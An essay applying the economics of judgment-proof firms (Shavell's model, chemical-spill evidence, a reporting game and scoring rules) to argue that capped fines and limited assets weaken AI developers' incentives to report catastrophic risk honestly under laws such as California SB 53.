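# Judgment-Proof AI Developers: How Limited Assets Weaken Financial Incentives for Honest Risk Reporting

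## Risk reports and the penalties meant to keep them honest

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages or penalties a court orders. For example, a $1 million verdict would put a haulage firm with one truck and no savings out of business, so its owner has no more reason to fear a $10 million verdict. Economists who study accidents have long used this idea to explain why some firms take too little care. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence too, because lawmakers have started using fines to get AI developers to report honestly how dangerous their systems might be.

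California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws of this kind, and a similar bill is before the U.S. Congress. The company that trains a system has run the tests, examined the failures, and seen what the system did before anybody added safeguards. Regulators, customers and rival firms see only the finished product and whatever the company publishes about it. But a developer that reports a serious risk may have to delay a release and lose customers to a competitor. In California, a large developer must comply with its own published safety framework. If that framework commits the company to hold back any model that crosses some danger threshold, an honest finding that a model has crossed it stops the release.

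### What a developer has to report

A risk report is a developer's statement, to a regulator or the public, of the catastrophic risk its system poses. California's rules are in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

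Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. Smaller companies report basic details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer, meaning one that took in more than $500 million with its affiliates in the previous year, must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may include all this in the "system card" that many companies already publish with a model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, not released to the public, of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

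The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would impose similar duties and add outside verification. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are adequate, and the developer would then file its own post-assessment report.

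Neither text requires a developer to state a probability. Suppose a company privately estimates a 2% chance that a release will cause a catastrophe. It could describe the risk in its report as "low, given our mitigations", and a prosecutor would have to argue about what "low" means. The U.S. House of Representatives bill comes closest, since it requires verifiers to weigh the "probability and magnitude" of a model's benefits and risks, but it doesn't require the developer to report either figure.

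### Missing, careless and false reports

A developer can fail to report risks properly in different ways, some harder to enforce against than others. Publishing no report is the easiest to enforce against, because anyone can see that the report is missing and no one has to establish the company's state of mind. Enforcement is harder when a developer publishes a careless report, such as one that is based on too few tests or omits a result because two teams did not talk to each other. In that case, the company believes what it wrote but had no good reason to.

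A developer misreports when it states a lower risk than it believes. To prove this, an enforcer needs evidence of what the developer believed, probably from internal emails, unpublished test results or a witness. Later events will seldom settle the question. If a company believes the risk is 2%, reports 0.1%, and nothing goes wrong, that outcome is consistent with both figures. Even a catastrophe would not strictly prove that the company lied, though it would lead investigators to search its emails.

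The laws differ in how they treat careless reports. SB 53 bans any "materially false or misleading statement" by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models, whether in a report or anywhere else. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but unreasonable statement still breaks the law. The FRONTIER bill covers fewer statements. It bans developers from *knowingly* making inaccurate statements in the public transparency report, with a similar good-faith exception. It also penalizes a very large developer for a material misrepresentation or omission in a post-assessment report, even if the developer did not know about it. Neither of the bill's rules mentions the confidential quarterly summaries on internal use, although the general federal crime of lying to the government would presumably cover them. Article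 101 of the EU AI Act, which governs fines for general-purpose models, covers negligent as well as intentional breaches.

SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk by all frontier developers, but its penalty clause covers only large ones. A smaller developer that lies about this risk therefore breaks the law without facing a fine under it.

One response to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised a different worry, that penalties for misleading statements about catastrophic risk make it safest for developers to avoid the subject. That seems right for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. It is less of a problem for the report itself, since the act requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments and the results. Still, a short, bland summary contains little that an enforcer could challenge as misleading.

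### What the fines come to

The table gives the main duties and the most that an enforcer could charge for breaking them.

| Law | Who must report | Main disclosures | Maximum fine | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; risk summaries only from those with revenue above $500 million | Risk assessments and results with each new model; quarterly summaries on internal use | $1 million per violation | In force |
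| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety framework; reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers, with heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk" | Model evaluations; assessment and mitigation of systemic risk; serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; the European Commission has had the power to fine since August 2026 |
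| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Frontier developers, with added duties in two larger size classes | Risk assessments and results with each new model; quarterly summaries on internal use; post-assessment reports from the largest | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation | Pending in committee; a sponsor is rewriting it |

The New York figures are the ones Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025. The Illinois legislature has also passed a frontier-model bill, SB 315, shortly before the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* in June 2026 compared the state laws with an earlier federal draft.

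According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators lowered the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception before the bill passed. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

The FRONTIER bill has bigger numbers in it, but they punish other conduct. If the Secretary of Commerce orders a developer to suspend a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, a company that defies the order faces up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who defies it willfully faces up to ten years in prison. A false risk report carries only the $1 million daily maximum. (An early version of California's vetoed SB 1047 threatened perjury charges, and the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary.)

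None of the federal figures is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan began to rework it and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The July text would have stopped states from enforcing their own rules on risk transparency, while Trahan's outline of November 19 would let stricter state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not released the full text by the end of the month, so the fines could still change. On December 2, Keith (2026),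 in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, it lapses and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

These penalties are small relative to OpenAI's reported revenue. Axios reported in September 2026, in "OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B", that the company was taking in nearly $70 billion a year. The figure comes from unnamed sources and OpenAI has not confirmed it, but it gives a sense of scale. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million in about seven and a half minutes, and $3 million, New York's penalty for a repeat violation, in about 22 minutes.

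The FRONTIER bill's daily rule helps less than one might expect. A court could arguably treat a false report as a new violation each day it stays uncorrected, but even then the penalty for a full year would be at most $365 million per false statement, which is less than two days of revenue.

The European fine is much larger. Three percent of $70 billion is $2.1 billion, or about eleven days of revenue. That figure is somewhat high, because the Commission uses the previous financial year's turnover, and a fast-growing company earned much less last year than its current rate suggests.

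### Expected penalties and limited liability

A fine's deterrent effect depends on its size and the chance that it will be collected. In the standard account, which the economist Gary Becker gave in 1968, someone deciding whether to break a rule compares the gain with the *expected penalty*, which is the probability of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty. If wardens impose a $100 parking fine one time in ten, a habitual offender pays an average of $10 each time, so a driver who values the space at $15 keeps parking there.

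For risk reports the rule needs three quantities. Call the fine F. Call the detection probability q, meaning the chance that somebody finds out a false report and punishes it while the penalty can still be collected. And call the gain from deployment G, meaning what the developer earns by releasing a system that an honest report would have stopped or delayed. A false report is then a losing bet only if

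q × F > G.

The rule assumes a decision-maker who cares only about average financial outcomes. Real executives may also fear a scandal, and some presumably dislike lying. Under the FRONTIER bill, the Attorney General could seek an injunction as well as a fine, and the injunction might cut short the gain from lying. The inequality therefore describes only the effect of financial incentives and does not predict how any particular company will behave.

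A hypothetical company, "the example developer", stands to gain $20 billion by releasing a system that an honest report would have held back. If the state were certain to catch and fine a single false statement, SB 53's $1 million maximum would leave the company $19.999 billion ahead, and a $2.1 billion fine would leave it $17.9 billion ahead. The FRONTIER bill's daily fine would have to run for 20,000 days, nearly 55 years, to use up the gain.

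Detection is not certain, and lawmakers have tried to raise q as well as F. SB 53 protects employees who assess these risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the authorities. The FRONTIER bill has no whistleblower section, but its verifiers would have access to unredacted records and staff. A verifier who concluded that something in a developer's post-assessment report was materially misleading would have seven days to tell the government. That could eventually raise q a good deal. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the market for verifiers "will take years to set up", and that in the meantime the bill would let developers decide whether to release their own dangerous models.

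If the chance of detection, q, stays low, the fine, F, must be larger to compensate. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the example developer would need to face a fine of more than $200 billion for honesty to be more profitable. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, the fine would need to exceed $2 trillion. No legislature has set fines close to that size, though in principle one could.

A company owes its own debts, and under limited liability its shareholders lose at most what they invested. If a court fined the example developer $2 trillion, somebody who had invested $1 million would lose that $1 million, but not their house or savings. The fine would fall on the company's own property, and the developer has only $500 billion that anybody could collect. So lawmakers might not be able to make risk reports honest by raising fines without limit.

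## Why penalties lose force beyond a firm's assets

The standard analysis of this limit is *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), which is about accidents rather than reports. Shavell considers someone who has $30,000 and might cause an accident that makes them liable for $100,000. That person will treat the accident exactly as if the liability were $30,000, since either amount would take everything they own.

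### Shavell's model

In the model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, x, which covers anything that makes an accident less likely. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm H. The total cost to society is therefore

x + p(x) × H,

and Shavell calls the level of care that minimizes this sum efficient. At that level, the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

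Suppose the law imposes strict liability, which means that the firm must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. A firm rich enough to pay in full then faces the same sum as society and chooses efficient care out of self-interest. But a firm with assets A that are smaller than H can only ever pay A, so it minimizes

x + p(x) × (the smaller of H and A).

When the possible harm exceeds a firm's assets, an extra dollar of care saves the firm only part of the harm it prevents, so the firm spends too little on care. Shavell proves that care rises with assets under strict liability, and that a firm with few enough assets takes no care.

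The example developer shows how large the gap can be. Assume that its system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if the developer takes no care, and that p(x) = 0.01e^(-x), with x in billions of dollars. This curve, like the company, is invented. Each extra billion removes about 63% of the remaining risk. If H is $10 trillion, society's cost in billions is x + 100e^(-x), which is lowest when x = ln(100), or about $4.6 billion of care. That much care reduces the risk to 0.01%.

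The developer can lose at most its $500 billion in recoverable assets, so its own cost is x + 5e^(-x). This cost is lowest when x = ln 5, or about $1.6 billion, which leaves a risk of 0.2%. The developer saves $3 billion on care, while the expected harm rises from $1 billion to $20 billion.

| Recoverable assets | Care the developer chooses | Resulting risk | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion or less | None | 1% | $100 billion |
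| $500 billion | $1.6 billion | 0.2% | $20 billion |
| $1 trillion | $2.3 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| $5 trillion | $3.9 billion | 0.02% | $2 billion |
| $10 trillion or more | $4.6 billion | 0.01% | $1 billion |

A developer with $100 billion or less in assets spends nothing on care, because even the first dollar of care would reduce its expected payments by no more than a dollar. Above that level, halving the developer's assets doubles the risk it accepts. Once the harm exceeds the developer's assets, the size of the harm has no effect on how much care it takes. A developer with $500 billion in assets spends $1.6 billion on care whether the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion or $100 trillion.

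Limited assets also encourage firms to take on risky activities that they should avoid entirely. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The plant might be a bad idea even with the best safety measures, but the utility considers only the $100 million it could lose.

The same problem affects the example developer's decision to release its system. Its private cost is $2.6 billion: $1.6 billion of care plus a 0.2% chance of losing $500 billion. It will therefore release any system that earns more than $2.6 billion. But even with efficient care, a release costs society $5.6 billion in expectation, so the developer would release a system worth $4 billion when it should not.

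A more valuable system can also do net harm because the developer takes too little care. If the $20 billion gain from deployment is the whole benefit to society, a release with efficient care would leave society $14.4 billion better off. With the care the developer actually takes, the expected cost is $21.6 billion, which leaves society $1.6 billion worse off.

### How far a negligence rule helps

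Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell sets that standard at the efficient level, so a firm that takes efficient care avoids liability altogether. Under strict liability, the same spending on care would only make liability less likely. The negligence rule therefore gives firms a stronger reason to take care, and some firms that could not pay for the full harm will still choose efficient care.

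The example developer has too few assets for the negligence rule to work. Meeting the standard costs it $4.6 billion, while falling short costs $2.6 billion, including the expected loss of its assets. It would meet the standard only if its recoverable assets exceeded about $3.7 trillion. Between that level and $10 trillion, only the negligence rule produces efficient care. Below it, negligence and strict liability produce the same behavior.

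Even this advantage of the negligence rule may be overstated. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* points out that a careless defendant can often avoid paying by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. With this causation requirement, the negligence rule can do better than strict liability, the same, or worse, depending on the type of accident. With the example developer's risk curve, the advantage disappears. The developer would pay only for the extra risk its carelessness created, and it would choose efficient care only if it had the full $10 trillion.

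A negligence rule also does little about excessive activity. A firm that meets the standard of care, rich or poor, pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to consider them when deciding whether to go ahead.

The good-faith exception in California's SB 53 is broadly similar to a negligence rule, applied to risk reports.

### Related limits on liability

Limited liability protects a company's shareholders from its debts, whereas a debtor is judgment-proof when it cannot pay everything it owes. A plumber who trades under her own name has no limited liability, but she is judgment-proof if she floods a skyscraper and cannot pay for the damage. A large corporation facing a small lawsuit can pay in full, so it is not judgment-proof even though its shareholders have limited liability.

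Bankruptcy discharge is a court order that cancels debts a debtor cannot pay. A debtor with nothing to seize can be judgment-proof without filing for bankruptcy. A discharge matters more to a debtor who expects to earn money later, because it stops creditors from claiming those earnings.

Some defendants escape liability because nobody identifies or sues them. *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (Summers 1983), an early economic analysis, and Shavell's paper both treated escaping suit and lacking assets as one problem, and later writers used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment-proof" interchangeably. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate the two problems. A chance of escaping court reduces expected liability proportionally, while a shortage of assets caps it.

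The distinction matters because courts can correct for the chance of escaping liability by raising damages. A developer with unlimited assets that expects victims to win only one time in ten would spend $2.3 billion on care instead of $4.6 billion, but a court could restore efficient care by multiplying damages by ten. Multiplying damages would not change the example developer's incentives, because it would already lose all its assets if victims won. If it also expected victims to win only one time in ten, its expected payment after a catastrophe would be $50 billion, and it would spend nothing on care.

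A legislature can also cap what a defendant owes. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan report, for example, that the U.S. Oil Pollution Act of 1990 set a limit of $350 million for an onshore facility. A cap weakens incentives in the same way as a lack of assets, except that legislators can fix the problem by raising the cap. SB 53's maximum fine is also a cap, and any large developer would reach it long before running out of money.

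### What happens when the assumptions change

Shavell assumes that an accident always causes the same amount of harm, but many safety measures limit the damage after something has gone wrong. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, find that when care affects only the size of the harm, a firm with limited assets takes either efficient care or none. Suppose the example developer could buy an emergency shutdown system that would cut the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion. It would lose its $500 billion in assets either way, so it has no financial reason to buy the system.

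When a firm can buy measures that limit harm separately from measures that prevent accidents, it may spend too little on the first and too much on the second. A shipowner, for example, may buy no lifeboats and then spend more than the efficient amount on navigation equipment, because a wreck without lifeboats costs the owner more.

Shavell also assumes that spending on care does not use up the money that would pay victims. In reality it often does, and Randolph Beard showed in 1990 that this can lead a firm to spend too much on care. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain why. If a firm would lose all its money in an accident, each dollar it spends on care beforehand leaves one dollar less for victims to collect, which in effect discounts care by the probability of an accident. The discount could matter for a firm that expects an accident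 one year in three, but for the example developer it is at most one cent on the dollar. Because spending on care also reduces the assets the developer stands to lose, the net effect is to lower its chosen care by about $1 million out of $1.6 billion.

This assumption also affects the choice between liability rules. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, concludes that when care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence, including in corporations.

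The calculations so far assume a risk-neutral developer, for which a 1% chance of losing $500 billion is equivalent to a certain loss of $5 billion. A founder whose whole fortune is in the company would probably consider the gamble worse than the certain loss, while shareholders with stakes in hundreds of companies might not. In Shavell's model of strict liability, risk-averse firms still take no care if their assets are low enough, but above some level of assets they buy insurance. If insurers can observe how careful these firms are and charge accordingly, the firms buy full coverage and take efficient care. Otherwise, they buy only partial coverage and generally do not take efficient care.

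A risk-neutral firm that cannot cover the harm never buys insurance voluntarily. For the person with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium on a $100,000 policy would pay for losses that they would never have borne. For the example developer, the share would be 95%. (Insurance is also one of the remedies that Shavell lists, along with minimum assets, liability for third parties, safety regulation and criminal penalties.)

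### The objection from future profits

Shavell's model counts only the assets a firm has at the start, and its most serious omission is the firm's future profits. A company that causes a catastrophe would probably also lose its customers, staff and permission to operate, so its owners would lose everything they expected to earn in later years. Economists who study banks call the value of staying in business a bank's charter value, and they expect banks with more of it to take fewer risks.

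These profits are not already counted in the firm's recoverable assets. A company's reputation and the loyalty of its engineers may be worth a great deal to its shareholders, but victims would have trouble selling either after a disaster, so owners can lose much more than victims can collect.

A developer that expects large future profits is safer than the simple model predicts, because it could lose those profits in a catastrophe. Suppose the example developer expects future profits worth $1 trillion today, on top of its $500 billion in recoverable assets, and would lose all of them in a catastrophe. With $1.5 trillion at stake, it spends $2.7 billion on care instead of $1.6 billion, and the risk falls from 0.2% to about 0.07%. This added incentive doesn't depend on a court, since customers can leave without waiting for a verdict.

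The underlying problem remains because the owners' loss is still capped. The developer's future profits would have to be worth $9.5 trillion to make efficient care worthwhile. The extra care also disappears when a developer is running out of money or falling behind its rivals, because it has little future profit left to protect and may see a risky release as its best chance of recovering.

Competition can even make future profits a reason to take risks. If delaying a release creates a 1% chance that a rival takes the developer's whole $1 trillion business, the delay costs $10 billion in expectation. Eliminating a 1% risk of catastrophe protects the same amount of future profit. A developer that thinks mostly about its future could reasonably decide that the rival is the bigger threat.

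### Evidence from chemical spills

In 1973 Allied Chemical stopped making the pesticide Kepone and subcontracted the work to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and its fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid.

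Economists Anna Alberini and David Austin retell this case in a study of whether firms with few assets are generally more dangerous. They compared U.S. states' cleanup laws for hazardous waste sites with chemical accidents that companies and others had reported to the EPA. Some states held polluters strictly liable, while others required proof of negligence. The number with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995. They had no data on companies' assets, so they treated plants with few employees as a stand-in for firms with little money.

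In the first results of *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998), states with strict liability generally had 30% to 70% more spills than other states with similar industry. For acids and chlorine, the number of spills rose with the number of small plants but not with the number of large ones.

States do not choose their laws at random. A state with many spills has more reason to adopt strict liability, which would make the law look like the cause of the spills. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, the published version of their follow-up study, Alberini and Austin (2002) report that strict liability reduces both the frequency and the severity of releases, with effects that vary by firm size. The working paper of the same title (Alberini and Austin, 1999) shows how they reached this conclusion. They counted the people injured by chemical spills at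 plants each year from 1987 to 1995 in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. A simple comparison suggested that strict liability more than doubled injuries. They then used each state's earlier spills, industry and politics to predict whether it would adopt strict liability, and analyzed that prediction instead of the law itself. With this change, strict liability appeared to cut injuries by about half, although changes over time offset part of that effect. In a separate analysis of only the strict-liability states, injuries fell by about 10% over five years.

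So liability deterred accidents on average. Analyzing the two groups of states separately revealed the difference between small and large plants. In strict-liability states, a 1% increase in the number of small plants was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no detectable difference. In negligence states, a 1% increase in the number of larger plants was associated with 1.73% more injuries, while the number of small plants had no reliable effect.

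This pattern fits Shavell's prediction that strict liability has less effect on firms with little to lose. It could also arise because large companies hand dangerous work to small ones, as Allied Chemical did. An earlier study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that many small firms entered the most hazardous industries after companies became strictly liable for workers' long-term illnesses. The spill data give the second explanation less support, since the share of plants with 20 or fewer employees rose only from 67% to 70% between 1987 and 1995, even as many states adopted strict liability.

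The evidence has other weaknesses. A plant with 15 workers may belong to a rich corporation, and the data did not show which firms carried pollution insurance. The data were also totals for whole states, so they could not show whether the small plants themselves had the accidents.

In Shavell's model, a firm's size matters only relative to the harm it could cause, so the results can apply to a leading AI company as well as to a small chemical plant. The example developer's assets equal only 5% of the damage from a $10 trillion catastrophe, which puts it among the firms with too little to lose. Chemical companies can learn from the accidents their industry has every year, but AI developers have no record of $10 trillion catastrophes, so the p(x) in a developer's calculation is largely its own private judgment.

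## When a developer gains by understating risk

Limited assets also weaken a developer's reasons to report its risks honestly. The developer in the example saved $3 billion by taking too little care. By understating its risk, it could earn the full $20 billion from a release that an honest report would have stopped, so its incentive to lie is several times larger than its incentive to take too little care.

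### The reporting game

A simple game shows when a developer profits from lying. The developer has finished a system and privately believes that deploying it has a probability p of causing a catastrophe. It reports a number to a regulator, who cannot observe p and allows deployment only if the number is below a published limit. Deployment earns the developer G, holding the system back earns it nothing, and a catastrophe costs it the smaller of the harm, H, and its assets, A.

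Suppose the regulator sets the risk limit at 0.2%. With a possible harm of $10 trillion, a 0.2% risk means $20 billion of expected harm, which equals the example developer's gain. If that gain is also the whole benefit to society, a release with a higher risk does more harm than good on average.

No current law works quite like this. The closest equivalent is a safety framework with a danger threshold. Under such a framework, the developer reports a finding instead of a probability but has the same reason to understate the risk.

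A developer whose true risk is below the limit can report it honestly and deploy. If the true risk is above the limit, the developer can report it honestly and earn nothing, or understate it, earn G and accept some chance of punishment. As before, the developer is risk-neutral and considers only money.

### Punishing only the catastrophe

Suppose that nobody checks the report, so the developer pays only if a catastrophe happens. Lying then earns it G minus p times whatever victims could collect. It fails to pay when

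p × (the smaller of H and A) ≥ G.

A developer that could pay the full $10 trillion would lose money by lying whenever its risk exceeded 0.2%. Because that is also the regulator's limit, this developer would never want to lie, and the regulator would hardly need its report. The example developer can lose only $500 billion, so it profits from lying until its risk reaches 4%.

Liability therefore deters the developer too little at every true risk between 0.2% and 4%. At a 1% risk, the expected harm from a release is $100 billion. The developer expects to pay $5 billion of that and earn $20 billion, so it expects to gain $15 billion by lying. If the possible harm were $100 trillion, the sensible limit would fall to 0.02%, but the developer would still lie at any risk up to 4%.

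A developer that believes the risk is 0.05% and one that believes it is 3% would both report a number below 0.2%, so the regulator learns from a passing report only that the developer puts the risk below 4%. A bigger lie also carries no bigger penalty, because after a catastrophe the developer loses the same $500 billion whether it reported 0.19% or 0.0001%. An extra fine for the false report would not add to this loss, since the victims' claims would already have used up the developer's assets.

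The 4% figure assumes that the developer keeps its $20 billion gain after a catastrophe, perhaps because it has already paid the money out to shareholders. If victims could seize the gain as well, the developer would have $520 billion at stake, and the threshold would fall only to about 3.85% (20/520). Future profits matter more. If the developer would also lose a future business worth $1 trillion, as in the earlier example, the threshold would fall to about 1.3%, which is still more than six times the limit.

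A larger gain raises the threshold, and G may be well above $20 billion for a company that fears losing its market. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that many AI firms worry more about falling behind competitors than about rare liability.

### Punishing the lie when someone finds it

A regulator could instead punish the false report itself, whether or not a catastrophe follows. The expected-penalty rule then applies, with detection probability q and fine F, so lying fails to pay when

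q × F ≥ G.

The fine F needed to deter lying does not depend on the probability of catastrophe p or the harm H, although raising F above the developer's assets A adds no deterrence. If the example developer faces a 25% chance of detection, an $80 billion fine is enough to remove the gain from lying, and the developer can pay it out of its $500 billion in assets. The same fine works whether the developer's true risk is 0.5% or 3%, and whether the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion or $100 trillion.

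Since the developer can pay at most $500 billion, q must be at least G/A, which is 4%. The catastrophe condition has the same ratio, so either way honesty requires at least a 4% chance that the developer loses everything it has. But a regulator can raise the chance of catching a lie, by hiring auditors or protecting whistleblowers, without making a catastrophe more likely.

| Gain from deployment | Lowest chance of losing all assets that deters a lie | Fine needed if the chance of detection is 25% |
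|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1% | $20 billion |
| $20 billion | 4% | $80 billion |
| $100 billion | 20% | $400 billion |
| $400 billion | 80% | $1.6 trillion, more than the developer has |

If a developer stood to gain $400 billion by understating risk, investigators would have to catch 80% of such lies to deter it. If they could also seize the gain, they would still have to catch 44%. Penalties for lying can deter a developer even when the potential harm exceeds its assets, but not when the gain from lying is large enough.

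The necessary fine also depends on when investigators find the lie. If they found it and stopped the deployment halfway through, the developer would lose half its gain, and the necessary fine would fall from $80 billion to $70 billion. An investigation that begins only after a catastrophe may uncover the emails that prove the lie, but by then the victims have claimed the developer's assets, so those discoveries do not count toward q.

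Fining a developer its entire $500 billion for lying deters lying at a lower detection rate than any smaller fine would, but it can also keep safe systems off the market, because investigators make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly condemn one honest report in twenty. An $80 billion fine then costs an honest developer an expected $4 billion, and the developer still releases its safe system. A $500 billion fine costs an expected $25 billion, which is more than the system earns, so the developer would not release it.

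### Penalties based on harm and on gain

Courts usually base damages on the harm to the victim, while an $80 billion fine for lying is based on the developer's gain. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, compare the two approaches and generally prefer the first. (This is the same Shavell who wrote the judgment-proof paper.)

The argument for basing penalties on harm rather than gain is that courts make errors. Suppose an act earns someone $1,000 and a court underestimates this gain at $950. If the penalty equals the estimated gain, the person still gains $50 and commits the act, whether it causes $2,000 or $200,000 of harm. If the penalty equals the estimated harm, even a poor estimate of a large harm will usually exceed $1,000 and deter the act.

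They illustrate the difference with a million invented people whose gains and harms vary independently from $1 to $100. When courts can misjudge each amount by up to $1, penalties based on gain reduce social welfare to 32% below its best possible level, compared with less than 1% for penalties based on harm. Even when courts can misjudge harm by up to $25, penalties based on harm reduce welfare by 4%, compared with 35% for penalties based on gain.

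However, their model places no limit on what a wrongdoer can pay. A penalty equal to the harm would be $10 trillion, but the example developer could pay only $500 billion. That is still 25 times its gain, more than enough to deter lying if the developer were sure to pay it. The penalty fails to deter because the developer pays it only if a catastrophe happens.

Penalties based on gain are even weaker if they apply only after a catastrophe. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an act that earns $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm. Someone who must give up the $100 only if the harm occurs faces an expected penalty of $50, so they go ahead. If the example developer had to give up its $20 billion only after a catastrophe, a 1% risk would mean an expected penalty of $200 million.

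So a penalty based on gain works only if the regulator collects it when it finds the lie and raises it to account for the lies it misses. The penalty is then G/q, the developer's gain divided by the chance of detection, or $80 billion in the example. A bond that the developer posts in advance can be the same size. This helps any scheme for keeping reports honest, because the necessary stake depends on what the developer gains from the lie. Many developers could afford that stake, even though none could pay for the catastrophe.

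The regulator may still underestimate the gain. If it believes that deployment is worth $19 billion instead of $20 billion, it sets the fine at $76 billion, and lying leaves the developer $1 billion ahead on average. Polinsky and Shavell suggest charging the estimated gain plus a margin for error, because smaller penalties may cost less to administer than penalties equal to the harm. A smaller penalty also suits a developer with limited assets. A $120 billion fine would keep the example developer honest even if its true gain were as high as $30 billion, or if the chance of detection were only 17% instead of 25%.

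Some laws already link penalties to gains. Polinsky and Shavell cite a U.S. environmental law under which penalties must at least equal what a polluter gains by delaying compliance, and a racketeering law that allows fines of up to twice the gross profits. A developer that understates a risk also gains from timing, because it avoids delay.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

Weather services and forecasting tournaments also want people to report the probabilities they believe, so they often use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and the eventual outcome into a reward. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as *proper* if forecasters maximize their expected reward by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected reward. A regulator could, in principle, use such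 a formula to set a developer's penalty without having to prove what the developer believed.

The best-known strictly proper rule is the squared-error score, or Brier score. The version in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) awards 1 minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The reward always lies between 0 and 1, which suits a developer that can lose only a fixed amount. A regulator could charge the example developer $500 billion times the squared error, so if it reported zero risk and a catastrophe followed, it would lose all its assets.

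Suppose the developer believes the risk is 1%. If it reports 1%, its expected penalty is about $4.95 billion, nearly all of it from the 1% chance of a catastrophe. If it reports 0.1%, its expected penalty is about $4.99 billion. The extra cost of lying is the stake times the square of the understatement:

$500 billion × (0.01 − 0.001)² = about $40 million.

The developer would pay $40 million to gain $20 billion. For a developer whose risk is just over the limit, reporting 0.21% as 0.19% would cost only $20,000.

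Researchers who forecast rare events know that some scoring rules can reward understating a probability. According to *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), a score based on absolute differences ranks a forecast of one-thousandth of the true probability above a forecast of four times the true probability. *The problem with the Brier score* warns that using the Brier score to calibrate forecasts would encourage people to predict very small or zero probabilities too often.

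The usual alternative is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. This score depends on ratios between probabilities, so reporting 0.1% instead of 1% is a serious error. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend it for forecasts of human extinction and similar disasters. They point out that if an event the forecaster called impossible happens, the forecaster can recover under the squared-error score but receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

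The penalty under the logarithmic score can be infinite, but a regulator can collect at most $500 billion from a company with $500 billion. Suppose the regulator therefore accepts no report below 0.1% and scales the score so that a 0.1% report followed by a catastrophe costs the full $500 billion. Reporting 0.1% instead of 1% then costs the developer about $1 billion in expectation. That is 25 times the cost under the squared-error score, but a twentieth of the gain from understating the risk.

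*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a formula designed for exceptional events such as earthquakes, which treats forecasts of "true" and "false" differently. With the same cap, it does no better, because the lie again costs about $1 billion.

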